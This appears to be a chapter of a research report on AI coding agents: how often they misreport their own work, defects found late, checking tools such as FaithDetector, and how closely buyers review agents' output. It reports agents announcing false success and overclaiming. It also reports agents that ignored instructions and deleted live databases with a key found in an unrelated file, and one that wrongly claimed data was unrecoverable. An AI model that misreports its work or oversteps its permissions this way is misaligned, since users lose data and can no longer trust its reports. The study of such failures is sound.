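### What developers object to

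In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. In about three-fifths of the sessions, the agent worked inside a code editor. In the rest, developers gave it instructions on the command line, where they usually hand over larger jobs. An AI model searched the logs for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded almost half of these for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts reviewed a sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine.

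In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by announcing success too early. One developer asked an agent to confirm, item by item, that a feature was complete. The agent reported that all ten tasks were done. The developer then tried the feature, and it failed because the database lacked a column. Two other problems were more common: agents broke an explicit instruction in 38% of episodes and misunderstood the developer's wishes in 27%. (An episode can belong to more than one category.)

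The share of episodes involving false reports grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but false reports did not necessarily become more common. Developers objected less often per message over time, so false reports may have become a larger part of a smaller total. The growth was not statistically significant within editor or command-line sessions alone. Some of it probably came from the spread of command-line agents, because false reports made up 27% of episodes in command-line sessions, compared with 20% in editor sessions.

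Command-line users objected about five times per 100 messages, compared with 13 times for editor users. The command-line agents may have worked better, or their users may have noticed fewer problems, since people who hand over larger jobs see less of what the agent does.

In about 90% of the episodes, developers lost only effort and trust, and just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. Tang and colleagues warn against concluding from this that agents are safe. When a log showed how a problem was resolved, the developer had to object first in 91% of cases, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in only 3%. Developers who leave an agent alone for hours lose much of the protection that comes from noticing problems and objecting.

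### How often reports are wrong

A count of objections leaves out every false report that the developer believed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* by checking reports whether or not anybody had complained. They chose sessions at random from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of command-line sessions that also supplied part of the data for the study of objections. They took one report from each session and compared it with the record of the agent's work up to that point.

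Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or it went beyond what they established. This standard is broader than the one for an overclaim. Some of these claims matter little, such as one agent's report that a list had "infinite scroll" when users had to press a button to load more.

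The researchers separately studied 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent overstated what its work had achieved. The agents had often done real work and passed tests, which made the false part harder to spot.

One of these cases concerned a pull request, a proposal to merge a contributor's changes into a project. The agent merged the changes with the project's code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the result to the project's main repository, while the pull request was linked to the contributor's own copy. The user saw that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried another branch name, which changed nothing, and then discovered that it had been using the wrong repository. It uploaded the work to the contributor's copy and confirmed that the pull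 request could be merged.

The user caught this error because the pull request page showed it. In another case, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy." The health check was real, but it was for the older version, which was still running. A customer who saw only the report and the healthy status would have had no reason to object.

### What a challenged report costs

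Across 286 cases, dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The median was three turns and 5.6 minutes, but one case in ten took more than 32 minutes. These times leave out what users spent reading, thinking and testing between messages. They include time the agent spent finishing the job, which the customer would have needed even if the first report had been honest.

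Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. The figure was still 30.71% excluding each user's first challenge. The broken software may have annoyed users as much as the false report did, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

A false report that the customer challenges costs little. If a developer who costs $100 an hour spends five minutes on each of the 4.3 turns, the customer loses about $36. A false report that nobody challenges could cost far more, like the $50,000 rounding error in the 1,000-file migration. Customers therefore mostly experience the cheap false reports, which gives them little reason to pay much more for an honest agent.

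The logs don't show whether annoyed customers changed vendors. A buyer also can't use them to find out which vendor's agent is more honest, because Claude models produced 95% of the responses in *SWE-chat* and most of the other logs don't include the model's name.

### FaithDetector and the price of checking

Yang, He and colleagues also built FaithDetector, an automated checker that runs on GPT-6 Astra. It receives an agent's report and the record of the work that led up to it, but none of the user's later complaints. It compares each claim it can check with the record, labels the claim faithful or unfaithful, and gives its evidence. Its instructions draw on the kinds of false claims the researchers had found, such as a real test result credited to the wrong version of a program.

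The researchers compared FaithDetector with a simple alternative, in which the same model received the same material and a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. They scored both on macro-F1. An F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of targets found, and macro-F1 averages the scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithDetector scored 93.06% and the simple request 80.42%. The published percentages imply these counts for the 2,356 claims in 409 reports:

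| | Unfaithful claims found, out of 484 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 42 |
| Simple request | 289 | 78 |

FaithDetector raised about one alarm per report, and nine in ten alarms were correct, much better than Advani's AI judges did on customer-service conversations. The tasks and models differ, but FaithDetector's design also helps because it has to find evidence for each claim.

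Yang, He and colleagues don't say how much the checker costs to run. It uses a model anyone can buy and reads a log that already exists, so a check should usually cost less than the original work. The simple request also limits what a seller of specialized checking software can charge. FaithDetector found 132 more unfaithful claims than the simple request did, or about one for every three reports. If finding each claim early saved the full $36, the specialized software would be worth about $12 more per report. Catching a trivial claim would save almost nothing, but catching a false claim about a security fix could justify a much higher price.

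Businesses may get worse results from FaithDetector because its instructions and test come from public software projects, and the researchers have not tried it on companies' private code. It also has the limits of any check against an agent's log.

### What users complain about

Most of what customers dislike about agents has little to do with honesty. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. An AI classifier found 4,367 posts in which a user described an agent mishandling a task. It missed about a third of the relevant material in a test against human labels, but 95% of what it flagged was correct. The posts contained 6,623 separate complaints:

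| What the agent did | Share of complaints |
|---|---|
| Wasted time or money, or stopped too early | 29.0% |
| Ignored instructions or departed from the plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresented its actions, tools, environment or sources | 17.3% |
| Misjudged what it was allowed to do | 15.7% |
| Was overconfident, flattering or too agreeable | 6.8% |
| Exposed private information | 2.5% |
| Passed a check without achieving the goal | 1.9% |

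About 10.3% of complaints were about agents reporting actions they never took, while 15.4% were about agents that kept running without making progress. A stuck agent is easy to notice and also adds to the customer's bill. These percentages reflect what people post about, and the researchers warn that they don't show how often each failure happens.

In July and August 2026, the researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read descriptions of five kinds of failure, said whether they had experienced each one, and rated it on five-point scales. People who had experienced a failure rated their willingness to keep delegating almost a point higher than people who only thought it plausible, and they considered the failure less serious. This suggests that customers learn to tolerate failures, but the researchers recruited people who use agents often, so anyone who had given up after a bad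 experience was unlikely to take part.

After an agent misrepresented its work, users tended to check more of it themselves. One participant, whose agent had gone beyond its task, threw away the changes and redid the job by hand. The participant now reviews every change instead of trusting the agent's summary, but rated the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. This extra checking is a demand for verification that customers meet with their own working time, and it never appears in a vendor's sales.

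### Three public failures

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. The agent deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to make no changes. Lemkin noticed and questioned the agent, which admitted the deletion but wrongly said the data could not be restored. He restored it anyway. Replit's chief executive apologized, promised a refund, and announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones. Lemkin welcomed the changes and continued to build with Replit.

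On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The company's founder described the loss in a public post (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent, made by Cursor and running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the software when it had trouble with a password or key. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and used an access key the agent had found in an unrelated file.

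Crane was monitoring the agent at the time, according to *AI agents behaving badly*, a collection of such failures by the accountancy body ICAEW. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the next day helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records and emails. When asked for an explanation, the agent accurately listed the rules it had broken.

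Railway recovered the data. In Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company announced that customers would now have 48 hours to undo any deletion, including one made by software. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that Crane, who had consulted lawyers and harshly criticized Railway, offered after the recovery to work with the company on better tools. Tom's Hardware had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic. The published accounts mention no compensation.

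Crane stressed that PocketOS had paid for the most expensive type of model and had given it explicit safety rules. PocketOS had therefore already bought what vendors recommend. The hosting company then added a safeguard at no extra charge, and it works equally well whether or not the agent is honest.

The third failure was a gradual decline that took weeks to establish. In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions after engineers on her team noticed that the agent had become careless. It was reading files about twice for every edit, down from 6.6 times. A script that detected the agent's attempts to stop early or avoid responsibility raised no alarms before March 8 and 173 in the next 17 days.

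Anthropic later attributed customers' complaints to three changes. In early March it had lowered the default amount of reasoning, in late March it had introduced a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and in April it had told the agent to write more briefly. Only the first two came before the audit. Anthropic reversed all three and reset subscribers' usage limits, giving them some extra use. Laurenzo's team had already moved to another vendor.

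The AMD team had engineers who could analyze its thousands of logs, so it could show that the service had become worse and act on it. A dental practice would have had neither the logs nor the engineers. The two founders whose databases disappeared discovered the failure without an audit, and both were willing to stay with the company that restored their data or improved its safeguards.

### What the records miss

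Publicly reported cases overrepresent failures that are impossible to overlook, such as the Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes (Fadilpašić, 2026, *I broke something*). An agent that skips a tenth of a file review and reports the review complete is unlikely to make the news.

The session logs allow a rough estimate of how many false claims developers leave unchallenged. Yang, He and colleagues started their study of challenged claims with 1,221 episodes of inaccurate reporting that other researchers had identified from developers' objections, or about one for every five sessions in *SWE-chat*. Each episode contained 1.3 disputed claims on average. When they checked one report per session, they found about 1.2 unfaithful claims in each. Developers therefore objected to at most about 24% of unfaithful claims. If a typical session has two such reports, the share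 falls to about 12%, slightly below the detection probability at which low-stakes buyers in the earlier numerical example stopped paying for careful checking.

This estimate differs from the true probability of detection because some developers notice a false claim and fix the work without comment, others discover it months later, and the search missed some objections. But these developers were present and could read code, so a business that leaves an agent alone and lacks the skill to check its work probably notices fewer false claims.

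Participants in the survey by Mittal and colleagues tended to rate the most serious kinds of failure as the hardest to notice. They also forgot failures they had noticed, and customers can't warn one another about failures they have forgotten. Only half of the participants could describe a specific failure before they saw examples. Of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but none of the 73 participants had mentioned it unprompted.

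Customers who leave are also largely missing from these records. Developers who abandon an agent's work may never save the session to a public project, and people who stop using agents have little reason to keep posting about them. The records are therefore better evidence of how remaining customers cope with false reports than of how many leave because of them.

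## Defects found late in AI-written code and research

A session log ends when the developer stops work, but some faults in the code do no visible harm until months later. Software projects keep a dated record of every change, so researchers can see when a project accepted a piece of code and when somebody had to repair it. The delay matters because the buyer has usually paid by then and may no longer know which agent caused the fault.

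### How long faults stay hidden

For *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026), Patel, Liao and colleagues collected 212 pairs of code changes from 35 popular open-source projects. In each pair, the first change introduced a fault and the second repaired it. The median time between them was 88 days, the average was 158, and the longest was 1,215, or more than three years. In 129 pairs, the fault made the program give a wrong result without stopping or showing an error. The changes date from 2021 to 2026, and the researchers didn't choose them for being written by AI, so the delays reflect software in general.

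One pair comes from Pytest, a tool for testing Python programs. A contributor changed how Pytest recognizes folders of installed packages, and the change passed its tests and a review. But the new method didn't recognize folders created by conda, a popular program, so Pytest began collecting test files that belonged to other people's packages. Users reported the problem 23 days later, and a fix followed within two days. The sample includes only faults that somebody found, and including those still hidden would probably raise the median.

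Patel and colleagues then gave the original tasks to 11 recent models without mentioning the later fault. On average, the models completed 60.7% of the tasks, judged by the tests that came with the original change. They completed the task and avoided the fault in only 14.8% of cases. About three-quarters of the solutions that passed those tests therefore contained at least part of a fault that the project discovered later. The researchers chose only tasks where the original human developers had missed the fault, so the result doesn't show that agents are worse than people.

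Buyers can't detect this weakness from an agent's test scores. Qwen3.8 Flash Next completed the most tasks, 92.0%, but its combined score, the share of tasks it completed while also avoiding the later fault, was only 20.8%. Claude Opus 5 had the best combined score, 24.5%. Models that received a description of the fault avoided it 91.2% of the time on average, so their failures came mostly from not anticipating it. Prompting Opus 5 to look ahead raised its combined score by 11 percentage points, but such prompts often reduced the number of original tasks that models completed. A vendor that trained its agent to look ahead might face the same trade-off and lose customers to a rival with better test scores.

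Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, followed AI-written code directly. They found about 302,600 changes that carried the signature of GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin in 6,299 public projects. They ran code-scanning software on the files before and after each change to see which issues the change had introduced, and then looked for the same issues in the project's latest version. Overall, 22.7% were still there:

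| Time since the AI introduced the issue | Share of issues still present |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 22.8% |

The share hardly depends on age, which suggests that developers remove most issues early and leave the rest alone. The comparison is rough because the age groups contain different projects and agent versions. Most issues are also minor. Code smells, which make code harder to maintain but don't break it, account for 89.3%, and developers may knowingly leave them in place. Correctness issues make up 6.0% and security issues 4.7%. The AI changes removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed.

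Some of the faults that lasted for weeks would have been easy to catch. In an Intel project, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, which caused an error when the program reached that line. A maintainer added the definition more than three weeks later. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, Devin used a variable that did not exist, and the maintainer removed it after 42 days. Free scanning software finds both kinds of mistake without running the program, so these faults lasted because nobody ran such a check or acted on its results.

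### Do agents leave more faults than people?

If agents leave no more defects that are found late than human programmers do, a business may see no reason to check the agents' work more closely than its own staff's. The evidence on whether agents leave more is mixed.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) studied changes that five agents made to popular open-source projects, mostly in the first half of 2025. The study looked for later changes that repaired them within 30 days, and confirmed the matches with an AI judge that had been tested against human labels. The odds of needing such a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's changes in the same projects over the same period (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

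*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Overall, developers and agents changed or deleted agent-written lines about as often as human-written ones, but they corrected mistakes in agent-written lines at a 49% higher rate (confidence interval 5% to 112%). Agents also introduced 1.51 times as many serious security warnings per line as people did.

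Other studies favor the agents. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that projects undid changes by two of the three agents it studied less often than changes by people. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found fewer scanner warnings in AI-written code than in human-written code, but about as many high-risk ones.

| Measure | Agents | People |
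|---|---|---|
| Changes with a confirmed repair within 30 days | 3.68% | 2.34% |
| Lines altered by a bug fix within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Changes later undone, Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Changes later undone, Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| Changes later undone, OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |
| Scanner warnings per 1,000 lines | 10.04 | 13.56 |
| High-risk scanner warnings per 1,000 lines | 0.514 | 0.52 |

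*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 accepted changes by agents with 2,275 by people in Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found no reliable change in how many problems projects labeled as bugs after adopting AI tools.

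The studies disagree partly because they count different things. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* also reports that when a person fixed a bug, an agent had made the previous change to that file less often than chance would predict. That comparison leaves out bugs that agents fixed, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 69.6% of the repairs to agents' work were opened by the same agent that had done the work. A measure based on human repairs can therefore miss many of the agents' faults.

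Comparisons of AI and human code also depend on statistical choices. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analyzed the same 854,139 lines of code in 88 ways. Code from agents that work under human supervision, mostly Copilot, usually stayed unchanged longer than human code. Devin works more independently, and whether its code stayed unchanged longer than human code depended on the method. Rahman and colleagues also repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data, and the result about corrections depended on how they identified corrections.

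Code can stay unchanged because nobody has looked at it, so a lack of changes doesn't show that it is good. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' proposed changes have no recorded human review. In Xia and Miller's data, agent-written code needed more maintenance, relative to human code, in projects that accepted more changes without review. Each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed changes was associated with about 6% more maintenance. Projects that review fewer changes may differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that some buyers who save money on review spend more on maintenance later.

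Agents' code probably needed somewhat more repair than human code in 2025 and early 2026, but only a few percent of changes needed a repair within the period these studies covered. These low rates make fewer late faults a weak selling point for an agent. A customer with 100 accepted changes would expect about four confirmed repairs in the first month if an agent wrote them and about two if people did, and could easily attribute the difference to chance.

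### Who does the repairs

The customer normally pays for repairs, even when the agent makes them. A vendor that charges for computation bills the customer for both the faulty change and the correction, so a late fault can bring the vendor extra revenue. A customer on a flat subscription loses staff time instead. Xia and Miller found that people made more than half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines.

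The repair is often cheap. Patel and colleagues classed 125 of their 212 repairs as work of less than 15 minutes, or less than $25 each at $100 an hour. Most of the potential loss comes from what the fault does before anyone finds it. If a rounding error in invoices costs a company the same amount every day, finding it after a week instead of 88 days avoids about 92% of the loss. A business may therefore get more for its money from a program that flags unusual results than from a better agent.

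Asking another agent to search for old faults is less effective. *PROBE* (2026) gave agents whole projects to audit and compared their findings with the bugs that maintainers later fixed. With a simple request, the agents found less than 1% of those bugs. With tools and instructions built for the purpose, the best of ten models found 20.8%, and at most 8.1% of any model's findings matched one of them. Many of the other findings were real bugs that maintainers did not choose to fix.

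The company with the 1,000-file migration has an expected loss of $2,500, so an audit with a 20.8% catch rate would be worth about $520 to it. The company would have to subtract the cost of the audit and the time its engineer spends on a dozen findings for each one that matters.

### Outages and the search for a cause

Outages should be the easiest late defects to trace to an agent, because a fault that shuts down a service is impossible to miss. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report suggesting that four in five organizations have had outages as a result of AI code. The figure includes any organization with at least one such outage, so a company that makes thousands of changes a year could be counted even if its agents rarely fail.

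The dispute over Amazon's outages shows how hard it can be to establish the cause. In March 2026, a senior manager at Amazon called a meeting about a series of failures on its retail site. An internal document for the meeting named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but the reference no longer appeared by the time of the meeting, according to Fortune (2026), which cited the Financial Times. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

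A December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud computing division was more closely linked to AI. A cost calculator was down for 13 hours after engineers let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes, according to a Financial Times report quoted by The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for programmers. The agent chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in. The fault wasn't hidden for long, and Amazon was both the customer and the vendor, so the case shows little about whether an outside buyer would have stopped using the agent.

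When AI-written code fails, an employee may bear the consequences instead of the vendor. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Code Causes Production Failure and Employee Firing at Indian Startup* (2026), a developer lost their job after releasing AI-generated code that brought down the company's live system. The company had strongly encouraged its staff to use AI coding tools. Developers who expect to be blamed for such failures have a reason to check an agent's work, but also to hide the agent's part in them.

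Faults can also stay hidden for months when AI is not involved. In November 2026, Microsoft's Outlook and Teams failed for customers around the world. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes the cause, a bug that Microsoft had introduced in July while fixing something else. The bug made servers lock up under a certain type of load, which did not occur for more than three months. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. A customer who reviewed an agent's work for the whole first month would have missed a fault like this one.

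### The Deloitte refund

Errors in a professional report don't cause a visible failure, such as a server locking up. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about 440,000 Australian dollars, to review a system that automatically penalizes jobseekers. The department published the report on July 4, 2025, and in August it emerged that some of the sources did not exist, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*.

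Chris Rudge, a welfare researcher at the University of Sydney, found errors in the report that the customer had missed. Rudge noticed more than a dozen invented points attributed to Rudge's own colleagues, according to Accounting Times. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, wrote that a corrected version quietly appeared on the department's website on a Friday before a long weekend. According to Willison (2025), a note in the new version dates it September 26, which is 84 days after the original.

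Deloitte admitted using AI and refunded just over 97,000 Australian dollars, about 22% of the contract, CFO Dive reported. The refund covered the final instalment. The department said that the report's main recommendations were still valid and that future contracts might include stricter rules on AI, according to SightsIn Plus. A senator called the refund a "partial apology for substandard work."

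The case partly supports the view that faults come to light and hurt the seller. Deloitte had finished the work before anyone complained, and it still lost money and got bad publicity around the world. But this depended on the department publishing the report and on a reader who knew the people it cited, and a confidential market study has no such reader. Anyone could also confirm the errors in minutes. It is much harder to judge whether Deloitte gave good advice about the penalty system, and the department kept that advice and paid about 78% of the contract price.

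### Invented citations in accepted papers

Expert reviewers of scientific papers also miss invented sources. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyzes the 100 invented citations that GPTZero found in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned. Three to five reviewers had approved each paper. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but its staff checked every flagged citation by hand.

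Invented citations in research papers rose quickly in 2025. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all papers from three major conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained at least one invented citation, and half of those came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. In research on computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers. The count at SIGCSE TS, the field's main conference, rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. One reference gave the title and venue of a real paper but listed a completely different group of prominent researchers as its authors.

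In all three studies, nobody looked for invented citations until the papers had been accepted. Software can search for a reference in a few seconds, but reviewers mainly judge a paper's ideas and results, and they gain little by looking up its references. In court, by contrast, a judge can sanction a lawyer for citing an invented case, and the opposing side benefits from exposing it.

Invented citations are also among the easiest research errors to find, because a search of a library catalogue can expose them. That search would not reveal that an agent had chosen an unsuitable statistical test or dropped inconvenient measurements, as it may do when analyzing data. It also would not reveal the kind of overclaiming that *K-Bench* found in agents' work for scientists. Reviewers who miss a citation to a paper that doesn't exist probably miss many of these subtler errors too.

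### When a machine can check the result

Formal mathematics has almost no such delay, because a proof checker accepts or rejects every step on the day of delivery. The buyer only has to check that the theorem is the right one, and a theorem is usually far shorter than its proof.

Most software falls between this and Deloitte's advice. A machine can check whatever the buyer has thought to specify, and the faults in Patel and colleagues' sample got through because nobody had thought of them. Once the projects had written a test for a fault, a computer could detect it in every later version. A software company can therefore still get some lasting value from a fault found late, by adding the new test to its collection and running it on the work of every agent it uses.

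Defects in advice and forecasts are much less likely to show up later. A company that follows an agent's recommendation to enter a new market will learn in a year or two whether sales were good, but not what they would have been with a better recommendation. It can still check the sources and calculations when the agent delivers the work. Buyers may pay to verify what is easy to check and rely on their trust in the brand for the rest.

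### Do people notice eventually?

Defenders of the market argument say that important failures come to light in the end. The observed delays don't refute them. In the model of reputation by Iyidogan and Ozkes, a seller values a dollar of next period's income at 95 cents. If a period is a month, the prospect of losing a customer later deters carelessness almost as well as the prospect of losing one now:

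| Delay | Where it occurred | Weight of the lost business, compared with an immediate loss |
|---|---|---|
| 42 days | Undefined variable in Firecrawl | 93% |
| 88 days | Median in Patel and colleagues' sample | 86% |
| 158 days | Average in the same sample | 77% |
| 1,215 days | Longest in the same sample | 13% |

Even if a vendor discounts future income by 5% a month, a three-month delay in punishment weakens its incentive only slightly. That rate is high, and a well-funded vendor would probably use a lower one. The incentive depends more on whether the customer can still punish anyone when the fault appears.

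Buyers have usually paid in full by the time a late defect appears. A business that buys an agent's work by the token has paid for all of it when the agent stops, so it has no final instalment to withhold. A 90-day warranty would help with only about half of the faults in Patel and colleagues' sample, because the rest took longer than 90 days to repair. Protection against late defects requires a longer warranty or an insurance policy.

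The model that made the mistake may also have been replaced by the time the mistake is found. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026 ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and by August researchers were testing Claude Opus 5. If Opus 4.6 had introduced a fault in April that took the median 88 days to repair, the fault would have come to light around July. The customer would then have to decide whether the old model's mistake was a reason to avoid the new one. The vendor would say the new model is better, and it might be right. Customers can still hold the mistake against the company, but each release makes old evidence less useful for choosing between agents.

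Finally, the customer has to know that an agent wrote the faulty line. A project's history lists a name for each change, but it identifies the agent only if the agent signs its work. Claude Code and Devin usually do. OpenAI's Codex makes its changes under the developer's name, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that fewer than 2% carried any marker. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* found only 843 signed changes by Codex in its data up to late 2025, although another collection lists more than 814,000 pull requests that Codex opened. A company that finds a rounding error in unmarked code may blame the employee whose name is on it. It can avoid this with almost no effort by requiring every agent to sign each change with its name and version.

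## Surveys and purchases: what businesses say, check and pay for

A business that traces a fault to an agent can give agents less freedom, check their work more closely, or buy tools and guarantees instead of changing vendors. Managers describe their policies in surveys, and project records show how closely developers check the work. Purchases would reveal the most about demand, but there is the least evidence about them.

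### How much freedom businesses say they give agents

In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose companies use autonomous agents said the companies let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, according to Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026), an article on the technology news site VentureBeat. By August, that share had fallen to 56%, and the share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future had risen from 20% to 42%.

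The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at companies that use agents. If the samples had been random, a 19-point fall would look too large to be luck, because chance would usually shift the result by no more than nine percentage points in a sample of about 118. But the respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and each month's group was different.

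The share had also risen before it fell. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* (2026) reports that it was 66% in VentureBeat's June survey of 157 respondents. If these figures reflected real changes, companies loosened their rules in July and tightened them sharply in August. Over the same month, the share using OpenAI's own tools for testing agents rose from 31% to 59%. Companies seldom change their tools or release rules that quickly, so a different mix of companies probably explains much of both changes. More of the August respondents had the final say on AI purchases, but Plumb found that the share fell within that group too, from 88% to 61%. The two months' samples may still have differed in other ways.

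The surveys agree more closely on how often tests fail to predict an agent's performance. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reported that half of the companies in the June survey had released an agent or AI feature that passed their internal tests and then failed a customer. The figure was just under half in July, and in August it was 61% of companies that test agents before release. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, on the July survey, reports in its headline that companies with this experience were the most likely to remove people from the process. These companies may use agents more, which would produce both more failures and more automation. Still, the result doesn't suggest that a failure makes a company insist on human review.

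A much larger poll asked when people trust AI. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 14,304 software developers and other technology workers answered this question:

| When respondents trust the output of AI tools | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk work only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work | 12.3% |
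| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, added up every answer that expresses some trust and got 87%, compared with 31% a year earlier. The two figures aren't comparable because the answer options changed. The 2025 question was about accuracy, and 46% of respondents said they distrusted it (Tech Brew, 2025). Our World in Data points out that the respondents aren't a random sample of developers, because frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey.

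The developers' use of AI is consistent with their answers. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well, where they can judge the result. Only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair live systems.

Managers report similar limits. Fortune (2025) described a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, sponsored by Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sells automation software. In the survey, 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own, and 43% trusted them only with limited or routine work. Yet 86% said their companies planned to invest more in agents over the next two years. In August 2026, the consulting firm Deloitte, which advises companies on adopting agents, reported that 61% of leaders expected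 most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them (*AI Agents are Only the Beginning*, 2026).

Businesses can choose what to delegate, so they can plan to spend more on agents they don't fully trust. A company that gives agents only work it can easily check has little need for an honest agent. But vendors lose sales on work that is harder to check, which gives them a reason to prove that their agents are reliable. The surveys don't show how much those sales would be worth.

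### How closely people check

By default, the coding agent Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and warns of "approval fatigue", when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users may also accept so many requests because most of them are sensible. Users can instead let the agent approve all its own actions. New users do this in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them do it in more than 40%, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, which cites a separate Anthropic study.

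Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's summary of the same study, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They seem to move from approving each step to watching for trouble. This works when the agent is visibly stuck or about to delete something, but users are unlikely to notice a rounding error this way.

Records of pull requests show what happens to finished work. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review of any kind, and the counts imply that a person reviewed only 16%. Many of these came from projects with little reviewing in general. The researchers also compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects. The table shows shares and averages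 calculated from their counts:

| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person or an AI | 71% | 65% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 30% | 31% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41% | 35% |
| Review comments per pull request, from people and AI | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Human comments on the work itself, per pull request | 0.43 | 0.74 |

People in these projects reviewed agents' work about as often as each other's but wrote about 40% fewer comments on it, counting remarks as brief as "looks good to me". A quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix an error.

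The records miss some checking, because a developer may read an agent's code before submitting it and leave no trace. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human work. If this developer counts as an independent reviewer, agents' work gets more independent review than human work; otherwise it gets less. The developer's check should count as evidence of demand, because the developer is acting for the buyer.

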